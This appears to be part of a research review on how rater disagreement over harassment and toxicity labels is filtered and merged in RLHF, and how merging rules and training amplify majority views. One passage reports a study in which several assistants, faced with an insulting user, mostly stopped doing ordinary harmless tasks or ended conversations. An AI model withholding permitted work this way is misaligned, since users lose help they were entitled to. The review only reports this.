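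The East Asian result is also fragile, since the pool had only 24 East Asian raters, men and women together. Many of the raters lived in India, but the regression had no term for country, so some of the apparent effect of being South Asian may come from living there. The raters were also judging safety in general, including misinformation and political bias, so an "unsafe" label may have nothing to do with harassment.

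Homan and colleagues also fitted a model that used only the rater and the conversation to predict each rating. It accounted for 59 percent of the variation in the ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60 percent. Demographics can help explain why some raters are stricter than others, but they improve the model very little once it accounts for how strict each rater is.

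### Rating replies to sexual harassment

A few studies come closer to the choice between a reply that jokes along and one that objects. For *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) sent 109 sexually harassing messages to voice assistants and chatbots and collected 2,441 replies. They then asked 472 crowd workers to rate how appropriate the replies would be in a workplace. Each reply received an average of 7.7 ratings.

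Polite refusal had the highest average score, 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jokes that did not encourage more harassment scored 0.43, and flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest, at 0.34 each. Men and women ranked the replies similarly. Jokes averaged 0.42 among men and 0.43 among women, and flirting averaged 0.34 among both. Scores differed more by age. Raters aged 45 and over put jokes last of the twelve kinds of reply, at 0.31, while the younger groups gave them between 0.43 and 0.45.

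This result is limited evidence that men are no more tolerant than women, because the team removed the most tolerant raters before comparing the two groups. It used replies from sex chatbots as test questions and excluded anyone who rated them highly more than 55 percent of the time. That is a reasonable way to catch people who aren't paying attention, but it also excludes people who sincerely approve of sexual replies. If more of them were men, the exclusion would hide a real difference between men and women. The comparison also included only 130 men and 60 women.

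*How should Conversational Agent systems respond to sexual harassment?* (De Grazia, Peiró-Lilja and colleagues, 2024) did find a difference between women and men. When a user asked the assistant to take off its clothes, the women tended to prefer a reply that called this unacceptable and named it as sexual harassment, while the men tended to prefer "I'm digital". The study had only 11 women and 11 men, so this difference is a hypothesis for a larger study to test. Both groups mostly preferred an assertive tone of voice to an angry or neutral one.

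More recent work evaluates newer replies but doesn't compare groups any better. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025), three evaluators compared AI-written responses to 100 cases of harassment with the study participants' original responses. They preferred the AI's response in 80.2 percent of cases. In later discussions, they sometimes thought that mild or joking harassment was better ignored. A developer needs to know whether people who have been harassed share this view, but a study with three evaluators can't establish that.

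AI assistants differ widely in how they handle abuse. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on harmless tasks while a simulated user became increasingly insulting. By the fifth message, Claude Fable 5 had objected to the user's tone in 47 of 48 conversations, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro never objected but ended half of its conversations. Claude Fable 5 always offered further help but did some of the task in only 7 of its 48 final replies, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5.

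These replies would suit a new rating study because they separate choices that the 2019 categories combine, such as setting a boundary and continuing to help. Guey and colleagues used AI judges, checked against human coders, to classify the replies. They did not ask which replies people preferred, so their results can't be used to tell whether preferences differ between groups. In both this study and Cercas Curry and Rieser's, the abuse was aimed at the assistant. People may be more relaxed about a joke when the target isn't a person.

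### What a group predicts about one person

Even a real difference between groups may be of little help in predicting an individual's ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using ratings by 5,002 of Kumar's participants. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that each member of a group behaves like the group's average. The researchers trained a model to predict each person's ratings from that person's other ratings, then added components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people between the groups at random.

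The real groups were no more useful than shuffled ones. For ratings by women, the model's accuracy score was 62.2 out of 100 without group information, 62.3 with it, and 62.4 with shuffled groups. No difference was statistically significant for any group.

The model in that study already had examples of each person's ratings, so demographics could add little. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) later trained a language model on 147,297 ratings from five datasets, including the smaller part of DICES, and tested it on people whose ratings were not in its training data. Adding their age, gender, race and education made almost no difference to its predictions. For people whose ratings were in the training data, these details did help, but much less than a plain ID number. They helped mainly when someone's combination of details was unique in the test data and so identified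 that person.

These results are strong evidence against the common shortcut of having a language model imitate "a 40-year-old Hispanic woman" instead of asking real women who fit that description. They are weaker evidence about harassment, because the 2025 study left out sexual orientation, religion and experience of harassment, three of the strongest predictors in Kumar's survey, and its datasets covered subjects such as politeness and sentiment. Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledge that a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues found the opposite, that demographics improved predictions and rater IDs made them worse.

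A group difference can matter for labels while being nearly useless for predicting individuals' answers. An example is the comment that 52 percent of LGBTQ+ raters and 40 percent of others call toxic. If 16 percent of the pool is LGBTQ+, as in Kumar's survey, someone who guesses "not toxic" for every rater is right about 58 percent of the time. Knowing who is LGBTQ+ improves this by less than one percentage point. But if five people rate the comment independently, a majority will call it toxic 54 percent of the time when all five are LGBTQ+ and 32 percent of the time when none are. The developer's choice of raters can therefore change many labels.

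People within a group also disagree a lot. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, measured agreement on a sample of 5,000 of Kumar's comments, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.28 among women and 0.25 between women and everyone else. Among men it was 0.24, slightly lower than the 0.26 between men and everyone else. One woman on a panel of five therefore doesn't reliably represent the views of women in general.

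The group under attack is also not always the strictest. In a second dataset, Pandita and colleagues describe a comment that mocked Democrats over abortion and Covid deaths. About two-thirds of the Democrats who rated it found it offensive, compared with 78 percent of the Republicans and all of the independents. This is a single comment, and political affiliation is not much like being a target of sexual harassment. Still, together with the East Asian women in DICES, it is a reason not to assume that adding raters from a minority will always make labels stricter.

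### How tolerant majority raters are

The evidence that majority raters tolerate more harassment is clearest for people who are not LGBTQ+ and people who have never been a target of toxic content. These groups made up about 81 and 71 percent of the participants in Kumar's survey. Both were less likely than other participants to call a comment toxic, by around 10 percentage points when opinion on the comment was fairly evenly divided. The evidence is weaker for White raters, with a small difference in Kumar's survey and mixed results in DICES.

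Men did not differ significantly from women in judging toxic comments or chatbots' replies to harassment, but psychologists have long found a modest gap when people judge harassment between humans. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Differences in Perceptions of Sexual Harassment* (Rotundo, Nguyen and Sackett, 2001) combined 62 studies. Women were more likely to call behaviour harassment, with an overall difference of 0.30 standard deviations, according to *An Updated Examination of Gender Differences in Sexual Harassment Perception* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). If the judgements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would be stricter than a randomly chosen man about 58 percent of the time.

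Researchers still dispute the size of this gap. *#Metoo or #Hertoo?* (2022) points out that one earlier review called the gap negligible, and that the earlier reviews mixed studies of people's own experiences with studies of invented scenarios. The evidence that men and women differ only over ambiguous behaviour is poor. In *The effects of sex and outcome expectancies on perceptions of sexual harassment* (2021), the gap was 0.33 standard deviations for a simple hello from a stranger online and 0.28 for a sexually explicit message. In *Experimental study of factors influencing observers’ perceptions and reactions to sexual harassment* (2025), Chinese women students rated coercion and unwanted sexual attention as more severe than men did, but not sexist treatment.

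Nearly all of this evidence is about whether people mark content as harmful. There is much less data on whether they prefer replies that go along with harassment, which is a different kind of tolerance. Someone can find the colleague's remark offensive and still like the joking reply, perhaps because it seems kinder to the user or less preachy. Cercas Curry and Rieser's raters mostly disliked flirting, but only after those who liked it most were removed. To learn whether majority raters prefer the joking reply, a developer will have to show them both replies and ask, without first excluding people whose answers seem unacceptable.

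If desensitization explains the finding about witnesses, raters who read harassment every day may also become more tolerant of it over time, whatever group they belong to. A developer could test this by mixing the same few harassing items into the work of new and experienced raters, and by showing those items to the same raters again after several months.

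## Separating real disagreement from careless or unstable ratings

Some disagreement in a dataset comes from people who weren't paying attention. Crowd workers earn more by finishing faster, and anyone can misread an item late in a long session. Developers who want to remove careless ratings usually look for raters who often disagree with everyone else, but this also picks out raters who sincerely hold minority views.

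Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the joking reply A to the objecting reply B. On such pairs, a rater who prefers B agrees with about 40 percent of the others. A rater who flips a coin agrees with 50 percent on average, and one who always picks the joke without reading the prompt agrees with 60 percent. A filter that removes the raters with the lowest agreement will therefore remove people who object to harassment before the coin-flipper.

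In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters of this kind, including MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often each rater gives the true answer. They used two datasets that still included the careless raters' answers. These were the smaller part of DICES, where the original researchers had identified 19 of 123 raters as careless, and a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, where the figure was 40 of 207.

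Two of the filters did slightly better than removing nobody on DICES, mainly when they removed 2 to 4 percent of raters, but none did on the survey. Once the filters removed more than about 5 percent, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine raters. Most careless raters gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. The filters work best at catching random answers, so they often removed sincere dissenters instead.

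### Asking the same rater again

On subjective tasks, it is better to compare raters' answers with their own earlier answers than with other raters' answers, as *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends. People may reasonably disagree with one another on these tasks, but they should still agree with their own earlier answers.

Even careful raters change their minds often. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged 75 pairs of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. They did so 74 percent of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons this gap could be chance.

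Suppose each person has a usual choice for a pair and departs from it at random with probability e. The chance of making the same choice twice is

(1 − e)² + e²

A repeat rate of 68 percent implies that e, the chance that a rating departs from the rater's usual choice, is 0.2. At that rate, two people with the same usual choice would agree only 68 percent of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73 percent of the time, so much of their disagreement may have been random rather than a difference of opinion. Random changes of mind also shrink the measured differences between groups. If 70 percent of one group and 40 percent of another usually prefer B, the recorded shares will be 62 and 44 percent, which reduces the gap from 30 points to 18.

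In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Twenty repeated items are enough to judge one rater only if the items are clear-cut. If careful raters repeat their choices 68 percent of the time, dropping everyone who repeats 10 or fewer out of 20 would remove 7 percent of careful raters and miss 41 percent of coin-flippers. If the items are clear enough for careful raters to repeat their choices 90 percent of the time, the developer can require at least 15 matching choices out of 20, which would fail about 1 percent of careful raters and pass 2 percent of coin-flippers. Pairs in which one reply is plainly wrong or off-topic are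 good candidates, and a pilot can show whether careful raters repeat their choices that often. Pairs that the rater first marked "much better" are not necessarily clear enough, because at the 74 percent repeat rate for those choices, the rule would fail more than 40 percent of careful raters.

A rater who always clicks the reply on the left will pass this test unless the developer swaps the two replies the second time. Swapping does not expose a rater who marks everything as harmless, so the developer also needs attention checks, which are items whose answer no sincere person would dispute, such as a chatbot reply that only repeats the user's message. One PRISM participant scored such a reply 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another.

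An attention check must not test the attitude that the study is trying to measure. Cercas Curry and Rieser's check did this by excluding people who rated sex chatbots' replies highly. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't treat a preference for the joking reply as a failed check. Honest people also fail checks occasionally, so a single failure is weak evidence of carelessness.

### Comparing the words that raters highlight

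Raters can also show what they based a judgement on. HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each with labels from three crowd workers, who chose "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal" and highlighted the words behind their decision. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used the highlights to check whether disagreements came from misreading.

Raters disagreed on about half of the posts. In the test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts, or 42.6 percent, divided raters only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. For each pair of raters who disagreed in this way, the team calculated

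overlap = words that both highlighted / words that either highlighted

If one rater highlights four words and another highlights three of those plus one other, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Among pairs of raters who chose different labels, 73.1 percent had an overlap of at least 0.3, and 58.2 percent had an overlap above 0.5. Some highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that they noticed the same content but had different thresholds for calling it hateful.

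The result is good evidence against random clicking but weaker evidence that raters' thresholds are stable. The highlights of raters who chose the same label overlapped about as much (0.568 on average) as those of raters who chose different labels (0.586). A hurried rater might highlight an obvious slur and then pick a label without much thought. With three raters per post and no demographic records, Muhumuza and colleagues could not tell whether the differences were cultural, personal or noise. They also checked only splits between "hate speech" and "offensive", while the bigger concern with harassment is raters who see nothing wrong.

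The team then trained classifiers on the posts. A classifier trained on majority labels was right on 80 percent of the posts where raters had agreed and 58 percent of the disputed ones. Training on the split votes made almost no difference. A version that imitated 106 individual raters and averaged their predictions did worse on disputed posts, at 55 percent.

Part of this drop occurs because the team counted the majority label as correct. When two raters outvote a third, one of the three picked at random matches the majority only 67 percent of the time, so 58 percent accuracy is less of a failure than it looks. The classifier's overconfidence is more worrying. When it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was still 71 percent.

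### Removing the less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues are more doubtful that ratings reflect settled opinions. Drawing on decades of survey research, they argue that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form a preference on the spot from whatever they notice. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. A rater might likewise prefer the joking reply on Monday because it seems kind, and the objecting reply on Thursday because the joke now seems to excuse the colleague. This rater isn't careless, and both answers contain some information.

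It is hard to say how often people score near-identical items inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues count a pair of such items as inconsistent if one person's scores for them differ by at least 15 points. They report that 20 percent of pairs in PRISM were inconsistent in one analysis and 55 percent in another, which used far more pairs.

Their most striking result is about harm ratings. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts. The data came from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who had 100 people rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to measure inconsistency indirectly. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

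inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

The team measured each rater's consistency by comparing how much their scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of unrelated prompts. Each random set had as many scores as the theme. A value of 1 means that the person's scores varied equally in both. The team then split the raters at the median, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

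Raters can score as inconsistent on this measure because they judge carefully. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from benign to dangerous. Someone who gives 10 to an academic question about self-harm and 95 to a request for instructions has made a sensible distinction, but the gap raises their inconsistency, while someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm looks very consistent. This could explain at least part of why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

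The 18.6 percent figure also needs careful reading. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters for each prompt and took the majority view. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half gave a different label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 percent, and panels from the less consistent half did so for 11 prompts. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the headline figure may combine the two comparisons. Some labels would also flip with a random half of the raters, because panels of five are small.

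Gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, education and politics barely predicted how inconsistent raters were, although a sample of 97 raters can't rule out small differences. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings in Li and colleagues' analysis, but they were no less consistent. This is some evidence that their stricter judgements are not just carelessness.

The less consistent raters were more permissive, so the filter mostly removed a point of view. A developer who worries about tolerance of harassment might welcome that, but they would be deciding whose judgement counts and calling it quality control. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

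Their findings and the HateXplain results can both be true, because raters can have different thresholds and also apply them inconsistently. Researchers could measure how much each contributes to the disagreement by asking the same people to label and highlight the disputed posts again a week later.

### Fatigue, mood and strain

Averaging many ratings cancels random changes of mind, but not changes that mostly go in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to stressful work or distressing content may change what raters prefer. They hypothesise that strained raters come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

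If a share f of ratings comes from people under strain, and strain raises their preference for a reply by δ, the overall preference rises by f × δ. If f is 20 percent and δ is 15 percentage points, a reply that would have won 50 percent of comparisons wins 53 percent. This raises its reward relative to the other reply by 0.12. At β = 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of the assistant giving this reply by 3.3. Filters based on agreement would not remove these ratings, because people who are strained in the same way agree with each other.

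These values are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the idea on rater data. The evidence they cite about strain comes mainly from content moderators. They plan a pilot study of three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model. The study could show whether training made the replies more unconditionally supportive, but not whether strained raters caused this.

A developer with timestamps could test the idea more directly by repeating items at the start and end of a shift and checking which way the answers change. If 30 raters each change one answer, and 23 of them switch from "harmful" to "harmless", chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 200 times.

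### Trolls and sincere minorities

Some live users mislabel chatbot replies on purpose. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) addresses this with latent class analysis. Several users label each reply as safe or unsafe. An algorithm sorts the replies into two clusters and estimates how often each user says "safe" about each cluster, adjusting its estimates until they fit the labels. The developer then assumes that the larger cluster contains the safe replies. A troll who consistently gives the wrong label is as useful as an honest user, because the algorithm in effect reverses that troll's labels.

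Ilagan tested this with 200 real utterances and 50 simulated users, assigning five users to each utterance. The inferred labels were highly accurate even when 90 percent of users were trolls who reversed nearly all their labels. When the same share of users answered mostly at random, the method did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote.

The algorithm also fails when most replies in a batch are unsafe, because it then swaps the two labels. It may be impossible to fit the model if users have rated too few replies in common, or if there are fewer than twice as many replies as users. The developer also has to leave out anyone who has used only one of the two labels, which could include an honest user who has seen only safe replies.

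For group bias, the method's most serious weakness is that it allows only one correct answer per reply. Suppose a batch consists mostly of disputed harassment, and users who have been harassed consistently vote "unsafe" where the majority votes "safe", and vice versa. The algorithm can't distinguish these users from trolls who consistently give wrong answers on purpose, so it may reverse their votes.

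*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) avoids this by letting each group have its own correct answer and judging raters' reliability against their own group. In simulations with an 80–20 split between two groups, its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But the simulated raters always gave their group's answer unless they were careless, and real groups are much less uniform. In Pandita and colleagues' data, women agreed with each other only slightly more than with everyone else, so a sincere woman who disagrees with most other women could still look careless.

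### When to drop, keep or re-ask a rater

*DICES Dataset* acknowledges that researchers need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error. Until those exist, a developer deciding whether to drop a rater should ignore how often that rater disagrees with the majority. The rule below uses only the rater's own behaviour, and its thresholds are starting points to adjust in a pilot.

| What the developer finds | What to do |
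|---|---|
| The rater fails several attention checks with undisputed answers, or keeps clicking the same position after the replies swap places | Drop the rater's judgements from training, but keep the records |
| The rater repeats at least 15 of 20 clear choices and often disagrees with the majority | Keep |
| The rater repeats clear choices but changes their mind on close ones | Keep, ask again about the close ones, and record how often they chose each reply |
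| The rater repeats fewer than 15 of 20 clear choices | Ask again with new items after a break, and drop the rater if the result is the same |
| The rater's answers drift in one direction during a shift | Keep the early answers, ask again about the later ones after a rest, and check whether colleagues drifted too |
| The rater is consistent, but their stated reasons show that they misunderstood the task | Clarify the instructions and ask again |
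| The rater has too few repeats to judge | Keep for now and collect more |

A developer can't ask most live users to rate a reply again. If a troll attack seems likely, having hired raters judge a sample of the disputed replies is safer than guessing from the votes which users are sincere.

Before deleting any ratings, the developer should compare the share of raters dropped from each group and build the labels both with and without those raters. If the rule drops 4 percent of raters overall but 15 percent of those who have been harassed, the attention checks may depend on opinion, or those raters may have had longer shifts or more distressing items. The developer should find out which explanation is right before training on the remaining ratings.

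## Merging ratings into labels: what majority vote and averaging do

Even after a developer has dropped the careless raters, many items still have several judgements that disagree. There are five common ways to turn them into training data:

- Majority vote: record the answer that most raters chose, and discard the others.
- Consensus only: keep the items on which all raters agreed, and discard the rest.
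- Averaging: give each answer the mean of its scores.
- Every rating: treat each rater's judgement as a separate training example.
- Stored split: record the share of raters who preferred each answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe the usual practice as a mix of the first two. Reward models learn to predict the majority label, and developers filter out contested items or give them less weight.

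### One disagreement under five rules

Suppose 80 percent of raters belong to group M and 20 percent to group W. On prompts like the one about the colleague's remark, 75 percent of group M prefer the joking reply A to the objecting reply B, but only 20 percent of group W do. The share of all raters who prefer A is

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.64

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 64 percent preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.64 / 0.36), or 0.58. A reward model trained on many such pairs will learn roughly this gap if the developer keeps every rating.

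Storing the split gives the same result. If s is the share of raters who preferred A, and P is the probability that the reward model gives to A winning, the loss is

−s × ln(P) − (1 − s) × ln(1 − P)

This is lowest when P equals s. The two rules differ only when some items have more ratings than others, because keeping every rating gives the items with more ratings more weight.

Majority vote gives a larger gap. If the developer assigns three random raters to each pair, the chance that at least two of them prefer A is

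0.64³ + 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 = 0.705

So 70.5 percent of the labels favour A, and the gap rises to 0.87, although nobody's opinion has changed. It rises because the developer has discarded the losing vote on every split panel, and most of those votes were for B. About half of the panels have no member of group W, and these choose A 84 percent of the time. Panels with exactly one member of W choose A 64 percent of the time.

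Hiring more raters per item makes this worse. The share of majority labels that favour A rises from 75 percent with five raters to 93 percent with 25. A larger panel identifies the more popular reply more reliably, but the label doesn't record how much more popular it is. A developer who pays for bigger panels to be fair to group W should therefore not merge their ratings by majority vote.

Keeping only unanimous panels has an even stronger effect. With three raters, 31 percent of pairs remain, and 85 percent of those favour A. The gap is 1.73, three times the original.

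Averaging adds nothing when raters simply choose between A and B. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the average is just the split, and rounding it gives a majority vote. Averaging matters when raters give scores, because strong feelings then count for more. Suppose all raters score their preferred reply one point above the other, except the members of W who prefer B, who score it d points higher. A's average lead is

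0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8 × d) = 0.44 − 0.16 × d

When d exceeds 2.75, B has the higher average, although 64 percent of raters prefer A. That may be the right outcome if members of W have more at stake. But averaging assumes that a point means the same to every rater, and it gives more influence to those who exaggerate. A small group that strongly resents any objection to sexist jokes could override the majority in the same way.

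Among these rules, only averaging can make B win here, and only if the raters' scores differ enough in strength. The others count all votes equally, so A stays ahead unless the developer changes the weights.

### Training widens the gap

In the ideal solution, penalized training multiplies the starting odds of A to B by exp(gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 1, a gap of 0.58 means the assistant chooses A 64 percent of the time, matching the raters. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the odds become about 315 to 1, and the assistant chooses A 99.7 percent of the time. The table compares the rules at β = 0.1 and shows what would happen if the developer asked only one of the groups.

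| Training data | Share favouring A | Reward gap | Odds of A to B at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating, or the stored split | 64% | 0.58 | 315 to 1 |
| Majority vote of three | 70.5% | 0.87 | 5,900 to 1 |
| Unanimous panels of three | 85% | 1.73 | 31 million to 1 |
| Group M only | 75% | 1.10 | 59,000 to 1 |
| Group W only | 20% | −1.39 | 1 to 1 million |

With a penalty this weak, users would see B at most three times in 1,000 conversations under any of the first three rows, so the choice between them hardly matters to users. The result depends on which reply has more than half of the labels. The merging rule makes more difference when the penalty is strong, or when the starting model strongly favours B. If the starting model writes A only 1 percent of the time, training at β = 0.1 raises that share to 76 percent with every rating kept and to 98 percent with majority labels.

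Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, in which a minority preference almost entirely disappears from the trained model's answers, even if the reward model has measured it perfectly. In their example, the reward model gives one answer a preference probability above 70 percent. At β = 0.1, the trained model gives that answer more than 99 percent of the time. By the same formula, a probability just over 61 percent is enough to pass 99 percent.

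Weak penalties are one cause, but Xiao and colleagues put more emphasis on the starting model, because the penalty carries that model's biases into the trained model. Suppose the starting model writes A nine times as often as B. Even at β = 1, the odds of A over B after training are 9 × 1.78, or 16 to 1, so A appears 94 percent of the time although only 64 percent of raters prefer it. If the starting model never writes B, no reward can make the trained model write it.

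The team checked how common such imbalances are by having two small language models write pairs of answers and comparing the probability of each answer under the starting model. One answer was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. The team suspects that length explains much of this, since each added word lowers a text's probability.

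This makes the experiment weaker evidence about lost opinions than it first appears. An assistant can object to the colleague's remark in thousands of wordings, so one particular objection may be far less probable than one particular joke even if the assistant objects half the time. A developer who wants to detect preference collapse should sample many replies before and after training and count the jokes and objections in each set.

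There may also be less collapse in practice than the formula implies. Developers usually stop training before it reaches the ideal solution, which Xiao and colleagues accept as a partial remedy. They also note that β can partly correct for errors in the reward model's estimates of the size of the gaps.

Their own remedy replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. At the new optimum, the assistant chooses A and B in the proportions that the reward model implies. But the bonus also spread probability over nonsense. One model's perplexity, a measure of how hard its text is to predict, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. The team therefore limited the bonus to answers reasonably probable under the starting model.

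With this change, the mismatch between Llama-2-7B and its reward model fell by 29 percent, from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 would be a perfect match. The team reports a larger drop of 41 percent for the smaller OPT-1.3B, but at β = 0.1. The team divided the rewards by β before measuring the match, so this model was matching preferences ten times as strong as at β = 1. At β = 1, the best result for OPT-1.3B was a drop of 24 percent. As a side effect of the method, Llama-2-7B's answers became more than twice as long.

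Even a perfect match would not solve the problem for users, because the woman who asks about her colleague's remark would have a 64 percent chance of getting a joke whether or not she belongs to group W. If the labels came from majority votes, her chance would be the inflated 70.5 percent.

### One reward for everyone works like a Borda count

With three or more replies, fitting a single reward can change which one wins, because each reply's reward depends on how it does against all the others.

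Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. A rater's group is one example. They proved that when such context exists, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. The name comes from a voting system in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. For an answer a, it amounts to

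Borda count of a = average, over the other answers, of the share of raters who prefer a

Suppose the developer adds reply C, in which the assistant refuses to discuss workplace matters. The 64 percent of raters who like the joke rank the replies A, B, C. The other 36 percent rank them B, C, A, since they would rather have no answer than a joke. So 64 percent of raters prefer A to B, 64 percent prefer A to C, and all of them prefer B to C.

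| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (jokes) | – | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| B (objects) | 36% | – | 100% | 68% |
| C (refuses) | 36% | 0% | – | 18% |

A beats each of the others in a direct vote, but B has the highest average because everyone prefers it to C. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, B's fitted reward is 0.12 higher than A's. When the data contained only A and B, A's reward was 0.58 higher. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

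Here the failure helps group W, but it can just as easily hurt it. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer B to A, a joking reply, and the developer adds a cruder joke that everyone likes less than A. If the other 40 percent prefer even the cruder joke to B, A's average win rate is 70 percent and B's is 60 percent, so A wins even though most raters prefer B. A developer can therefore change the outcome with the same raters by generating more bad jokes or bad refusals for comparison. It is worth counting how often each kind of reply appears in the pairs and what it is compared with.

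Raters can exploit this too. In the table's example, the people who like the joke could put A back in first place by claiming to prefer the refusal to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is well known for creating this incentive to misreport. The incentive is probably a minor concern with hired raters, who seldom know which replies will compete, but live users who coordinate could act on it.

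The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can fit any pattern, and comparisons between randomly chosen answers. Real preference data meet none of these conditions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's further objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an enormous number of related answers, and the model itself changes while the developer collects data. The Borda count is therefore more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting how a particular reward model will behave.

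Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college, with mostly high-income users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favour leaving it out. This spares most users a moment's reading, but low-income students may then be unable to afford college. The team proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from such comparisons alone.

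If raters disagree in the same pattern about every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. A uniform pattern seems unlikely for replies to harassment, since people who have been harassed may react very strongly to the joke and hardly at all to the refusal. To check, a developer has to ask raters how much better one reply is, or what harm the other would do, and not just which they prefer.

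### An experiment that compared the rules

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested merging rules on real ratings of gender-related content. They took prompts that mention gender from existing test sets and had a chatbot without safety training answer them. One prompt asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". To vary the answers, they sometimes told the chatbot to reply as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

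The team recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, almost all from the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. The 1,761 different prompt-answer pairs had an average of 3.1 raters each. Raters gave different scores in 85 percent of cases, though this counts even a difference of one step.

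Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. This figure is an odds ratio of 0.82, according to the regression results in the extended version of their study (2025). If 40 percent of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35 percent of men would. Ethnicity and political views had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. This is somewhat stronger evidence of a gender gap than in the survey and chatbot studies where men and women barely differed, perhaps because all the content in their study was about gender.

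The team then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' toxicity from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's.

Models trained on ratings from liberals scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservatives, and models trained on ratings from White participants scored 0.046 higher than those trained on ratings from Black participants. Black participants had rated the original answers higher for emotional awareness, so their ratings provided less signal to change the model.

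To compare merging rules, the team used everyone's toxicity ratings and again trained all seven models with DPO. The second column counts labelled answers, not the preference pairs the team made from them.

| Merging rule | Approximate number of labels | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest answer on the scale | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
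| First rater's answer only | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Consensus only | 260 | 0.039 |

In this experiment, the merging rule affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53 percent more than majority vote did. The difference between the two rules was 0.084, more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

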